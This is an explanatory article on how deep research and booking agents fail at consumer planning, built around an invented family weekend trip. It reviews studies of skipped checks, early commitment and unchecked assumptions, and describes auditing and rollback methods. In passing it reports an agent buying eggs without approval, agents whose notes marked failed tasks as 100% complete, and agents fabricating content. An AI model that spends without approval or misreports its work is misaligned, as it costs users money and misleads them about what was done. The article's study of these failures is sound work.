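# How Deep Research Agents Fail at Everyday Consumer Planning, and Which Checks Help

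## What these agents do, and where a plan can go wrong

A deep research agent is an AI system that plans its own searches, reads web pages over many steps and writes a report or a plan from what it finds. Some can also fill in forms, make reservations and pay on websites. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released one in February 2025, built mainly for people who do research for a living in fields like finance or engineering. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), the company also recommended it to shoppers choosing a car, an appliance or furniture, and gave a personalized report on the best commuter bike as a sample request.

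Planning a holiday is in one respect harder than surveying a scientific field, because the conditions on a trip, called constraints, have to be met at the same time. One wrong train can make an itinerary useless, while a long report with one wrong fact in forty is still mostly useful. A constraint is explicit if the user states it ("under $700") and implicit if it comes from the world, like a museum's closing day. The agent has to find the implicit constraints itself.

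### From request to plan

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) models an agent's work with only three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet (the line or two of text under a link). A fetch returns the text of one page. Everything returned is added to the agent's history, which its language model uses to choose the next action. The full record of a run, including its searches, pages, reasoning and answer, is called the trajectory.

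An agent plans a trip in roughly these steps. It reads the request and identifies the constraints, then splits the job into smaller questions, such as which trains run and what the museum costs. For each question, it searches, reads the snippets, opens the pages that look useful, and searches again if they don't help. It compares the candidates, picks some, stops searching, and writes the plan, usually with links to its sources. *QUEST* (2026), which describes a method for training such agents, outlines much the same process. In some products, the agent then books or pays.

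*Rethinking Deep Research from the Perspective of Web Content Distribution Matching* (2026) puts the sequence into symbols. A planning step maps the task $T$ to sub-questions $s_1, \dots, s_n$. The agent works on each $s_i$ in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing until a stopping rule ends it, which yields a sub-result $r_i$. A last step, $\Psi$, combines these into the answer:

$$A = \Psi(T, \{r_1, \dots, r_n\})$$

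Only the request and the sub-results go into $\Psi$. Information about which pages a sub-result came from, and how reliable they were, is lost unless the sub-result includes it. So when the agent writes the plan, a hotel price from an old blog post can look the same as one from the hotel's own booking page. Splitting the task also separates questions that depend on each other. "Which train?" and "which museum slot?" are separate sub-questions, but the train has to arrive before the slot begins, so something has to check the times once both questions are answered.

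Real products follow the formula only loosely. OpenAI trained its 2025 system on hard browsing tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its successful attempts shape its later behavior. According to the company, the system learned to backtrack when new information called for it. This ability is important for planning because an agent without it cannot change its first choice of train. Each run took 5 to 30 minutes.

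*Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that research is "deep" when the search covers many concepts and requires reasoning along the way, even if it doesn't end in a long report. By this definition, research for a one-page itinerary can qualify.

### Chatbot, research agent, acting agent

A chatbot answering from memory does none of this. Its language model writes a reply from what it learned in training, so it gives a museum's opening hours as they were at some point before the training ended. A research agent looks things up and reports what it finds, and a person decides what to do next. An acting agent also books or buys things.

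People easily confuse these because one product can do all of it from the same text box. In early 2025 OpenAI still offered them separately, with GPT-4o for conversation, deep research for long investigations, and Operator, an agent that used a web browser. That July it merged deep research and Operator into a single product, ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for the release, lists the risk that the agent "may inadvertently buy the wrong product". Operator had already made a $31 purchase of eggs without its user's approval. Among other safeguards, OpenAI trained the new agent to ask for approval before it completes a purchase or sends an email.

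An agent can also mix memory with research in a single run. If it finds too little evidence, it can fill the gap from its model's memory, a failure that Yu and colleagues call synthesis hallucination, and the finished report may give no sign of it. An agent with access to live data may also fail to use it. For *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026), the travel-industry publication Skift connected apps from Booking.com, Expedia and Viator to ChatGPT. ChatGPT at first replied that it could not use them, and each one took extra prompting to get working. Claude, Anthropic's rival model, handled such connections with little trouble. This was a small hands-on test, and it shows only how the products behaved in July 2026.

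### An invented weekend trip

In this invented example, two parents with two children ask an agent to plan a weekend in a city two hours away by train, for no more than $700. On Saturday they want to visit a museum that uses timed tickets. The agent proposes the 8:10 train, the museum at 11:00, one night in a family room and a train home on Sunday. The train costs $180, the museum $80, the room $260 and food $150, for a total of $670.

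Nothing on the page looks wrong. Here are three things that could be, each of them enough to spoil the plan on its own.

Skipped verification means that the agent relies on a fact it could have checked but did not. For example, it might take the 11:00 slot from a snippet on a ticket-comparison site without opening the museum's own page, which shows that the 11:00 slot has sold out and the first one with four places left is at 4:30. The error occurs between searching and opening pages, and one more fetch would have prevented it. If nobody notices before Saturday, the family reaches the museum with five and a half hours to fill, or goes home without seeing it. Yu and colleagues have a very similar category, "surface-level skimming", for agents that rely on snippets and do not open the source.

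Premature commitment means that the agent accepts a claim or makes a choice before it has enough evidence, and later steps build on it. Suppose that early in the run the agent reads a timetable and chooses the 8:10 because it is the fastest train. It then picks an 11:00 museum slot to suit the arrival time and a hotel to suit the station. Many pages later, it opens the railway's booking page and finds only two seats left on the 8:10. The 10:10 has room for the whole family, and a 1:00 museum slot would have suited that train at the same price. But half the plan now depends on the 8:10, so the agent puts one parent and one child on that train and the other two on the 10:10, which gets them to the museum more than an hour after their slot began. That wastes $40 of tickets and splits the family for the morning. In this version the agent did check the seats, but only after it had chosen the train,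 and it did not reconsider that choice.

The closest labels in Yu and colleagues' taxonomy are "premature stopping", where the agent stops searching before it has the evidence the task needs, and "sourcing bias", where it relies on early or prominent sources and leaves conflicts between sources unresolved. Neither matches exactly, because an agent can commit early in a run and continue for a long time afterward.

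An unchecked assumption is a guess that the agent uses to fill a gap in the request or the evidence and then treats as fact. The parents never mentioned the children's ages. The agent priced both as under 12, but one is 13 and pays the adult rate, which is $30 more on the train and $10 more at the museum. That raises the total to $710, $10 over budget. The agent makes this error when it reads the request, and web searches would not expose it because only the family knows the children's ages. The agent has to ask, or at least state the assumption in the plan where a parent will see it. The same kind of guess would matter far more if the unmentioned fact were a nut allergy and the agent were choosing a restaurant.

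The three errors can overlap. If an agent assumes a train has seats available without checking, one careful researcher might count the error as an assumption and another as a skipped check. This makes counts from separate studies hard to compare.

### Harm, and whether anyone can undo it

In consumer planning, harm means that a person loses money or time, has a trip fall through, or is put in physical danger, as with the allergy or a walking route that ends after dark. A harm is reversible if the person can undo it in time and at little cost.

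Mistakes are harder to undo when the agent also does the booking. If the agent only writes the plan, every mistake in the family's weekend stays reversible until a parent pays for something. If the agent has already bought the train tickets and a non-refundable room, the family has lost $440 by the time anyone opens the museum's page. The family can't recover a lost Saturday, but whether it can recover its money depends on the seller's terms and the date. For example, a room with free cancellation until Thursday can no longer be cancelled for free on Friday.

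The terms for purchases made by agents are unsettled. Kahn (2026), in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, reported from an industry panel in June 2026. Melissa Bridgeford, who runs a company that makes shopping agents, said there was still no agreement on how to handle fraud, refunds and returns. Courtney Robinson of the finance platform Akoya said companies were negotiating liability for unintended purchases among themselves, with no common standard. Another panelist, Matt Maher, thought customers would blame the shop regardless. If his agent bought an unwanted blazer from the Gap, he would complain to the Gap and expect his money back. Whether a mistaken purchase can be reversed may therefore depend on the merchant's goodwill.

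### Error, wrong plan and loss

An error in a trajectory, a wrong plan and a loss to a person are different events, and each can happen without the next. If the 11:00 slot happens to be free, the plan works even though the agent never opened the museum's page. Yu and colleagues note more generally that a faulty process can produce a correct response, and that researchers can learn little from an incorrect response about where the process failed. A wrong plan may cause no loss if a parent follows the link on Thursday and finds the slot gone. Families also lose money on trips without any error by an agent, such as when a storm stops the trains.

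For losses that do start with an agent's error, the chance of a loss is roughly a product:

$$P(\text{loss}) \approx P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{wrong plan} \mid \text{error}) \times P(\text{loss} \mid \text{wrong plan})$$

A check can target any of these terms. Making the agent open the source page should lower the rate of errors. A program that tests the finished plan against the constraints can stop an error from turning into a wrong plan. A confirmation step doesn't change the plan, but it lets the user prevent the loss if they know what to look for. For example, a parent approving a $180 train purchase sees the price on the confirmation screen but not the museum's calendar.

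Most studies either count errors in annotated trajectories or score the plans, as DeepPlanning does for a set of travel and shopping tasks. Neither kind measures what happens when people use the plans. A check that halves the errors in a study could therefore reduce losses by much less than half if people would have caught most of those errors anyway, or by more than half if it removes the errors that cause the largest losses.

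### The products of late 2026 and the models in the tests

Most agents that act for ordinary consumers arrived in the second half of 2026. In August, Google's conversational search began completing hotel bookings, with the hotel remaining the formal seller (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout*). Customers pay through Google Pay, and the first release was in English in the United States (Corry, 2026, *Google rolls out new travel features in AI mode*). In September, Booking.com introduced Lola, an AI travel agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*).

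Booking Holdings, the parent company of Booking.com, has a second agent, Vayo, which it launched in October as a private beta, a trial for a limited group of users (Booking Holdings, 2026). In November it announced that Vayo could book every part of a trip (Booking Holdings, 2026). Vayo books through a direct link to the supplier's system or by operating the supplier's website as a person would, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *Booking.com母公司推AI訂位功能 連競爭對手商品都能代訂* (2026). If a supplier refuses outside bookings, Vayo sends the traveler to the supplier's own site to pay. In November, Stoltz (2026) reported in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* that United Airlines, for example, has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers.

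OpenAI's personal agents are called dots. The company lists travel arrangements among their jobs, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. On December 2 it extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. In one everyday use described in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that the price of a television the user recently bought has dropped by $300, checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. Payments are more restricted. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment service, open at first only to US Pro subscribers, that requires a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*,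 notes that OpenAI aims to give the agents more control eventually, so the confirmation step may change.

Most published tests used models from 2025 or the first half of 2026, which stronger models have since replaced. For example, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran their agents on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, MiroThinker-30b and Step-3.5-Flash. At launch, dots ran on GPT-6 Astra and had their own cloud computer and connections to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the announcement.

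The error rates in those tests probably overstate how often current products fail, but measuring by how much would require rerunning the tests. The kinds of error should stay relevant longer than the rates, because even a stronger model has to open the booking page to learn that two seats are left and ask the user how old the children are.

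## What annotated records of agent runs show

To count these errors, someone has to read records of agent runs and mark where they go wrong. This is slow because the records are long. The failed search runs collected in *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averaged 65,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), about the length of a short novel, and three-quarters of that came from search results and web pages. But a reader can use the record to check things the finished plan doesn't show, such as whether the agent ever opened the museum's page.

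### 2,790 runs, read span by span

The largest of these collections comes from *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The study used 465 tasks from three public test sets, GAIA, XBench and BrowseComp. Three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) attempted every task once in each of two agent frameworks, MiroFlow and OAgent, for a total of 2,790 runs. A framework is the software around a model that runs its searches and keeps its history.

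The tasks are hard questions with one right answer. For example, the agent has to find how many points two snooker players scored between them in an unnamed match. It has to identify the match from clues about each player's high-scoring turns, the year the loser turned professional and the month the referee gained international status.

Raw logs are full of retries and formatting, so the researchers cut each run into spans, which are stretches of steps with one local goal, such as listing candidates or checking a date. A new span begins when the agent changes what it is looking for, which candidates it is considering or the criteria it is testing them against. Rewording a query doesn't start a new span, so six searches for the same museum's opening hours would form only one.

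A span counts as an error if the agent adopts, relies on or finalizes a mistaken, unsupported, contradicted or premature judgment that affects the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent later corrects don't count. Two language models from different families proposed possible errors in each run. Two human experts from a pool of seven then read the whole run, accepted, rejected or added labels, and settled their disagreements. Each of the seven spent more than 300 hours on this.

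The team also gave every span one of eight stage labels, such as planning, retrieval or decision-making, and every error one of 18 fault labels. To develop the fault labels, the team had three models explain in free text why each marked span was wrong, used a clustering procedure to group 4,631 short reasons into candidate types, and merged or split those types by hand.

Of the 2,790 runs, 67.7% contain at least one error. The share is 97.3% among runs that ended in a wrong answer and 36.9% among runs that ended in a right one. These three figures also fix the share of runs that failed, $f$:

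$$0.973f + 0.369(1-f) = 0.677 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx 0.51$$

It follows that runs with a marked error failed about 73% of the time, and runs without one about 4%. A marked error is therefore a strong sign of failure, though roughly a quarter of the runs with one still succeeded.

In one of those lucky runs, the question asked for the title of an essay on the Crimean War. One clue was that the essay's author had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. The main agent passed the search to a sub-agent, which reported that the historian Alexis Peri matched the description, including the seven talks. The log contains no searches by the sub-agent that would support this. The main agent repeated the claim, said it had also confirmed the other clues, and gave the correct title. Anyone grading only the answer would give it full marks. The equivalent in the family's weekend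 plan is the 11:00 museum slot that nobody checked and that happened to be free.

### The commonest faults are not the most damaging

The most common fault Wang and colleagues found was the evidence gap, where the agent asserts something that nothing in the run establishes. Runs with evidence gaps failed less often than runs with any of four rarer faults: missed checks, anchoring on an early candidate, misread constraints, and searching among the wrong set of candidates.

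Part of the reason may be that an unsupported claim can still be true, especially if the model learned the fact in training, while a candidate that breaks one of the question's conditions is wrong however well the agent documents it. In a weekend plan, an opening time without a source is often right, but if the agent misreads "$700" as a limit per person, adding sources won't fix the plan. In the product from the background section, evidence gaps mostly raise the chance of an error, and the rarer faults raise the chance that an error makes the plan wrong. A check that only requires a citation for every claim would therefore target the most frequent fault and might miss the ones that do more damage.

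This is a correlation, though. A harder question could produce both more anchoring and more wrong answers without the anchoring being the cause.

In the snooker run, one bad commitment led to more errors. Early on, the agent proposed the 2021 UK Championship final before testing it against all the clues. It soon called the match a strong candidate and looked up when Zhao Xintong turned professional. The answer, 2016, fell in the range the question gave for the losing player. Zhao had won that final, but the agent used the date anyway. It also spent several spans researching the referee and never went back to look for another match. The next section, on experiments, covers *DeepRewind* (2026), a method for predicting and repairing such commitments.

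Errors also cluster at certain stages. Only 2.9% of retrieval spans contain an error, against 60.5% of decision-making spans and 51.8% of spans where the agent writes its final answer. The retrieval rate is low partly because the definition of an error excludes failed searches and tentative guesses, so a search span can hardly count as containing an error unless the agent also commits to something in it. A search that the agent should have made but didn't has no span, and the error tends to appear later, when the agent decides without the missing evidence.

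Liang and colleagues labelled 1,243 failed runs by eight newer open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), including GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6, and gave each run a single root cause. The most common was candidate mismanagement, at 27.2%, which includes committing to a candidate too early, dropping a good candidate, and failing to update when better evidence arrives. In 22.8% of the runs the agent never searched where the decisive evidence was, and in 19.1% it accepted an answer that broke a stated condition. The team first counted premature commitment separately but merged it with similar categories because the labels overlapped, so the study has no separate figure for it.

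In a quarter of these failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in text the agent had already retrieved, so more searching wouldn't have helped much. Agents that searched more had fewer failures from missing evidence (the correlation across the eight models was −0.88), but a larger share of their failures came from mishandled candidates and ignored conditions.

In the annotated runs, 45.9% of the decisive errors came in the last third of the run, so a check on the first plan would come too early to catch them. After the decisive error, the agents made an average of 16.7 more tool calls and generated 47.1% of all their text. For a consumer, those later steps could include bookings.

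### Auditing a run claim by claim

Wang and colleagues also built an automatic auditor, DRIFT, which follows claims through a run instead of judging each span separately. It works in stages:

1. A model reads the whole run and keeps a ledger of the claims that mattered. For each claim it notes where the claim first appears, where the agent begins to depend on it, and which later spans reuse it.
2. The model compares each claim with the evidence in the run and grades the support as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. A claim that rests only on a search snippet is weak.
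3. Specialist prompts examine the doubtful claims, with separate prompts for such matters as constraints, sources and calculations.
4. A final pass traces each bad claim through the run and marks the spans that commit to it, build on it or put it in the answer. Ideas that the agent tried and dropped get no mark.

In the family's case, the ledger would include the claim "the 11:00 slot is available". The claim is weakly supported because it came from a snippet, and it became important when the agent chose a train to fit that slot.

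To test DRIFT, the researchers picked 1,000 runs with clear errors and compared it with a single prompt that asks a model to read the run once and list the bad spans. They scored both with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged spans that are errors) and recall $R$ (the share of errors that the auditor flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

They also measured how often each method found the first error in the run. All the results below are percentages.

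| Model doing the audit | F1, single reading | F1, DRIFT | First error, single reading | First error, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 | 50.5 | 10.3 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9 | 52.5 | 14.9 | 20.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9 | 54.9 | 11.3 | 24.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 | 48.4 | 15.7 | 19.9 |

DRIFT raised F1 by 17 to 33 points. Running the same models in general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, helped far less and sometimes made the results worse. On the snooker run, most of the simpler methods flagged only the mix-up between winner and loser, while DRIFT, running on Claude or DeepSeek, marked all four bad spans, starting with the premature choice of match.

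Even with DRIFT, no model found the first error in more than a quarter of the runs, and the best result on the 400 harder runs was 12%. With GPT-5.4, a DRIFT audit also used about three times as many tokens as a single reading. Because all 1,000 test runs contain an error, the test can't measure how often DRIFT would raise a false alarm on a clean run. The false alarm rate would matter in a travel product, because people who see a warning on every itinerary will soon stop reading the warnings.

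DRIFT only locates errors, while an auditor built by Liang and colleagues also writes instructions for repairing them. At best, it found the exact decisive step in 44.9% of their cases. They then resumed 213 failed Kimi-K2.6 runs from the step the auditor had picked, with its instructions added, and 17.4% reached the right answer, compared with 9.4% when the same tasks were restarted from scratch and 5.6% when a general request to reconsider carefully was inserted at the same step. However, the researchers knew from the answer key which runs had failed, and a family's agent has no answer key.

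### Two other sets of labels

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the phone maker OPPO, examines long reports rather than the short answers that Wang and colleagues studied. The team's benchmark, FINDER, has 100 research tasks with 419 checklist items, and the systems they tested passed between 45% and 72% of the items. From about 1,000 reports, the team derived DEFT, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes. Five language models proposed descriptions of what had gone wrong, and the team narrowed these to 51 concepts and then, with human experts, to the final 14.

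The most frequent failure in DEFT is fabrication (18.95%), where the agent invents professional-looking methods, data or cases. The second most frequent is gathering too little outside information (16.30%), where the agent relies on memory or prior assumptions when it should search. Failure to verify accounts for 8.72%, and rigid planning for 5.60%. These percentages are shares of all the failures the team labelled, not of reports.

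Rigid planning differs from anchoring on a wrong answer. In one task, Perplexity's agent had to review twenty years of research on corrosion inhibitors, using statistics from publication databases. It planned 11 chapters and then found that it couldn't reach the databases. It kept the plan and filled the chapters with material it had generated itself. Similarly, an agent planning a trip might be unable to load a railway's timetable and fill in plausible departure times to avoid gaps in the itinerary.

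Yu and colleagues used the labels introduced in the background section to count each model's errors, which differed sharply. Premature stopping was the main error in 75 of 100 runs by GPT-5-mini on XBench, but in only one of 100 by MiroThinker-30b on the same tasks. On BrowseComp, MiroThinker's biggest problem was poor search queries, with 47 cases in 100 tasks. The two models were closer on skimming snippets there, with 20 cases for GPT-5-mini and 17 for MiroThinker.

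Yu and colleagues used other categories to classify failures in long reports, and again the systems failed in different ways. Of 100 reports by an agent on GPT-5, 51 drifted from the user's instructions and 10 neglected contradictions or relied too much on one source. An agent on Step-3.5-Flash drifted in only 7 but made unsupported claims in 80, and it neglected contradictions or relied too much on one source in 23. A rule that makes an agent search longer would suit GPT-5-mini but would probably do little for an agent that already searches at length with bad queries.

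FutureSearch's *How Deep Research Agents Fail*, an undated account of early commercial products, describes a similar contrast. Asked for the original source of a claim about a shortage of cybersecurity workers, OpenAI's agent failed to read an interactive map, gave up and named the wrong source. Perplexity's agent persisted and found the right one. But on a question about excess deaths in the UK, Perplexity's agent ran essentially the same search six times. We can't tell from these anecdotes how often agents give up too early or repeat a failing search, but they do show that "keep trying" is the right instruction for only some failures.

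### How the labels line up with the three errors

The table lists the labels in each taxonomy that are closest to skipped verification, premature commitment and unchecked assumptions. None of these researchers set out to count those three failures specifically.

| Source | Skipped verification | Premature commitment | Unchecked assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Source verification error; constraint check omission | Overanchoring error | Unsupported commitment, in part |
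| Zhang and colleagues | Verification mechanism failure | Rigid planning strategy, in part | Insufficient external information acquisition, in part |
| Yu and colleagues | Surface-level skimming | Premature stopping and sourcing bias, both in part | Synthesis hallucination, in part |

Skipped verification matches best, since all three teams have a label for it.

Premature commitment is harder to isolate because one run can fit several labels. In the snooker example, the agent chose a match too early, then misapplied a fact about the winner, then left the clue about the referee unresolved. A researcher who may assign only one label per run has to decide which of these errors caused the failure.

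Unchecked assumptions fit worst, mainly because of the tasks. A benchmark question usually contains everything the agent needs to know about what the user wants, so the agent doesn't have to guess details such as the children's ages. The remaining guesses are about evidence. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, the agent had to list the fruits in a painting and found a description that mentioned watermelon, pears and lemons. It treated this as the full list. Its later searches mentioned bananas, which are in the painting, but it concluded that the painting had none and that the question must be mistaken. The agent could have corrected this assumption by looking at the picture. To learn the children's ages, an agent would have to ask the user, and these records contain almost no evidence on whether agents do.

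Some labels don't fit in the table. Calculation errors, badly worded searches and padding can each produce a bad plan without any of the three errors. The most important omission is the misread constraint, where the agent has the condition but misunderstands it. Wang and colleagues associate this, among other faults, with failure. Opening another web page won't fix a misreading, but a program that tests the plan against the condition might, if whoever writes the test has read the condition correctly.

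### Skipping a check and checking badly

"Skipped verification" may also be too narrow a name for what goes wrong in checking. Hua, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CLI-Universe*, examined failed runs by agents that type commands into a computer terminal to write software, process data or administer systems. They assigned each failure one main cause. For all four leading models that they compared, problems with verification formed the largest class, at 47% to 60% of failures. (The class also includes stopping too early.)

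Within that class, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex failed in almost opposite ways. Opus ran a check that was too shallow to catch the problem in 36% of its failures, and ran no check or an incorrect one in another 20%. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the shares were 10% and 47%. On the family's trip, a shallow check would be opening the museum's home page and seeing that it opens on Saturdays, without looking at the ticket calendar. A rule to "verify every booking" changes little for an agent that habitually checks this way, because it already treats such checks as verification, so the rule would have to specify what to look at.

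It is uncertain how far this carries over to travel and shopping. In a terminal, an agent can often run a test and see immediately whether the program works. A weekend itinerary has no such test, and a web page may be out of date or fail to load. The labels also come from a language model, GPT-5.4, which had to pick a single cause for each run. The label "no or incorrect verification" combines skipping a check with doing it wrong, which a designer would want to separate.

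### Who applied the labels, and what they knew

Labels are judgments, so it matters whether different people would give the same ones. The best figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, so an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Between human experts and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alpha ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 on reports by two agents. That is good agreement, but it applies to DEFT's three broad groups (reasoning, retrieval and generation). Two readers could agree that a failure belongs to retrieval and still disagree about whether the agent failed to search or failed to verify.

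Wang and colleagues had two experts annotate every run. They describe how the experts settled disagreements but not how often these occurred. Liang and colleagues used one annotator per run, from their own team. In both projects, the annotators started from errors that a language model had proposed, which saves time but can steer them toward the model's interpretation.

Hindsight is probably a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues showed their experts the correct answer next to each run. Someone who knows that a run failed will look for where it failed, and a guess that would seem harmless in a lucky run can look decisive. This may have widened the gap between failed runs, 97.3% of which had errors, and successful runs, 36.9% of which did. Hindsight can't explain the 36.9%, because the experts marked those errors even though they could see that the runs had succeeded. Some procedures require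 hindsight, such as the audit in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which involves judging whether an error lies on the path to the run's observed failure.

Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, and its prompt for search tasks included the correct answer. In seven of their eight combinations of model and test set, the share of runs without errors came within five points of the share of correct answers. The exception was GPT-5-mini on XBench, where 41% of answers were correct but only 19% of runs were labeled error-free. A judge that sees the answer and looks for faults mainly in the wrong runs would also produce this close match, which Yu and colleagues take as support for their taxonomy. Human experts using a different definition of error found errors in more than a third of successful runs. A fairer test would have two groups label the same runs, with only one group seeing the correct answer.

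The stage at which runs fail also depends on the tasks. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) assigned each failed run to the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, about 78% of failures came from exploration, before the agent had found a reliable direction for its search. On GAIA, about 6% did, and more of the failures arose when the agent put its answer together. Both benchmarks use fact-finding questions and still differ this much, so the percentages from either are a poor guide to how agents fail at holiday planning.

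Gan, He and colleagues (2026) came closer to everyday use in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*. They tested GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop and a map service, and had people review the runs. In the best setup, the agent completed 63 tasks. For the 102 it failed, reviewers identified the first error that seriously reduced its chances. The most common, in 31.4% of these runs, was scrolling up and down without finding anything new. In 12.7%, the agent answered before it had the evidence or had confirmed its action, and in 7.8% it left a form incomplete or didn't save it. Only 2.9% were unsupported guesses. On one task, the agent entered the dates for a sales report but stopped without running the report. A travel-planning agent might similarly enter the dates for a room without booking it.

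In the same review, people found that the automatic scorer had wrongly marked 9 to 14 completed tasks as failures in each of four setups, often because of formatting. In seven of the 102 failed runs, the agent's own notes listed the task as 100% complete, so a booking that an agent reports as finished may need to be checked against the seller's confirmation page.

Even these tasks are shorter than planning a weekend. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, found that failures compound as tasks get longer and that success on the parts doesn't reliably carry over to the whole. An agent could look up the train, the museum and the hotel correctly and still put together a weekend plan that doesn't work.

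## Experiments on early commitment and untested assumptions

Wang and colleagues found only a correlation between anchoring on an early candidate and failure. Researchers can test whether one causes the other by changing one thing, such as the first evidence the agent sees or the wording of the request, keeping the rest fixed and comparing the results.

### Planting evidence before the search starts

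*DeepRewind*, from the University of British Columbia, applies this method to premature commitment. Its baseline, the freely available research agent Open Deep Research, worked on 100 tasks from each of two benchmarks, DRBench and LiveDRBench. The team measured each report's recall, which is the share of a reference list of insights that the report recovers.

In one experiment, the team planted synthetic evidence in the agent's notes before it had searched for anything. The evidence supported a target claim, contradicted it, or was only loosely related to it. The team then counted how often the agent avoided adopting the planted position until it had independent support from the web. The baseline agent, running on GPT-4o, did so in 43.8% of runs with planted supporting evidence and 38.2% with planted contradicting evidence. The recall of its reports on DRBench also fell, from 16.2% with nothing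 planted to 13.5% with contradicting evidence. Only what the agent saw first had changed, so early evidence can itself cause a bad commitment.

A second experiment varied the belief the agent started from. A commitment here is a claim that the agent accepts and builds on, and it counts as premature if evidence collected later in the same run overturns it. Specifically, the later evidence must come from a source with a reliability of at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, it must contradict the claim with a strength of at least 0.6, and the computed belief in the claim must end up below 0.5. The measure is a share:

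$$PC = \frac{\text{accepted commitments later overturned}}{\text{all accepted commitments}}$$

The agent started either from a single proposition drawn from the question or from one of five competing answers the team had ranked by plausibility. All figures are percentages for GPT-4o.

| Starting belief | Overturned, baseline agent | Overturned, with DeepRewind |
|---|---|---|
| Single proposition | 31.7 | 13.1 |
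| Most plausible of five | 24.0 | 8.5 |
| Least plausible of five | 46.4 | 20.2 |

In the baseline column, a poor starting point nearly doubles the share of commitments that later fail, compared with a good one. In the family's weekend plan, the starting point might be the top train result from the first search.

Settling early is not always a mistake. If the 8:10 has four seats left, choosing it early does the family no harm. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) calls early settling "premature" only when it prevents a useful revision. To detect settling, it proposes running the same task several times and comparing the model's internal activations at the same step. If they are very similar, the model has probably settled on a reading of the task, though that reading may be correct.

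### The commitment gate and the rollback

The right-hand column of the table shows the effect of a control layer, also called DeepRewind, that the team added to the same agent. It works as follows:

1. The system records the run as a graph. The nodes are sources, evidence, claims, competing answers, assumptions, commitments, plan steps and pieces of draft text, and the links show which of them support, contradict or depend on which others.
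2. When the agent is about to accept a claim, a second language model reads the graph and predicts what accepting it would change.
3. The system computes a risk score and blocks the commitment if the score is above 0.35. It also blocks any claim with substantial evidence on both sides and a belief near 0.5. After a block, the agent can search further, keep its alternatives open or reword the claim.
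4. If the claim passes, the system stores a trigger, which describes the kind of evidence that would overturn it. A monitor compares new evidence with the trigger.
5. If the trigger fires, the system withdraws the commitment and marks the plan steps and draft text that depend on it as out of date. Findings with independent support stay. This rollback needs no further calls to a language model.

The risk score combines how hard the commitment would be to undo with the chance that the agent would miss a mistake:

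$$\text{IRR} = \frac{\kappa + \lambda + \gamma}{3}, \qquad q = \text{IRR} \times (1 - TC)$$

IRR, or irreversibility, is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1: how much the commitment narrows the alternatives ($\kappa$), what share of the evidence on the claim contradicts it and would be set aside ($\lambda$), and how much work would have to be redone if the claim failed ($\gamma$). $TC$, or trigger coverage, is the estimated chance that later research would expose a mistake. The system blocks the commitment if $q$ exceeds 0.35.

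Suppose an agent is considering the 8:10 train. Choosing it almost rules out the other trains, so $\kappa = 0.9$, and nothing the agent has read contradicts the choice, so $\lambda = 0$. Six later items depend on the train. With the study's settings, each item takes 3 units to withdraw and redo, out of a budget of 20, so $\gamma = 18/20 = 0.9$. The average of these three values is 0.6. If the agent has no firm plan to open the railway's booking page, $TC$ might be 0.2, which gives $q = 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$, and the gate blocks the choice. If opening that page is the next step, $TC$ might be 0.8, which gives $q = 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$, and the agent may go ahead.

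The score can't block anything when the second model gives no estimate of $TC$ and the agent has no contrary evidence yet. The system then uses 0.5 for $TC$, so the highest possible score is $\frac{2}{3} \times 0.5 = 0.33$, just under the threshold. Agents are often in this position early in a run. The error analysis in *DeepRewind* describes a related failure, in which reliable but incomplete evidence led to a low $\lambda$ and the agent committed before exploring the alternatives.

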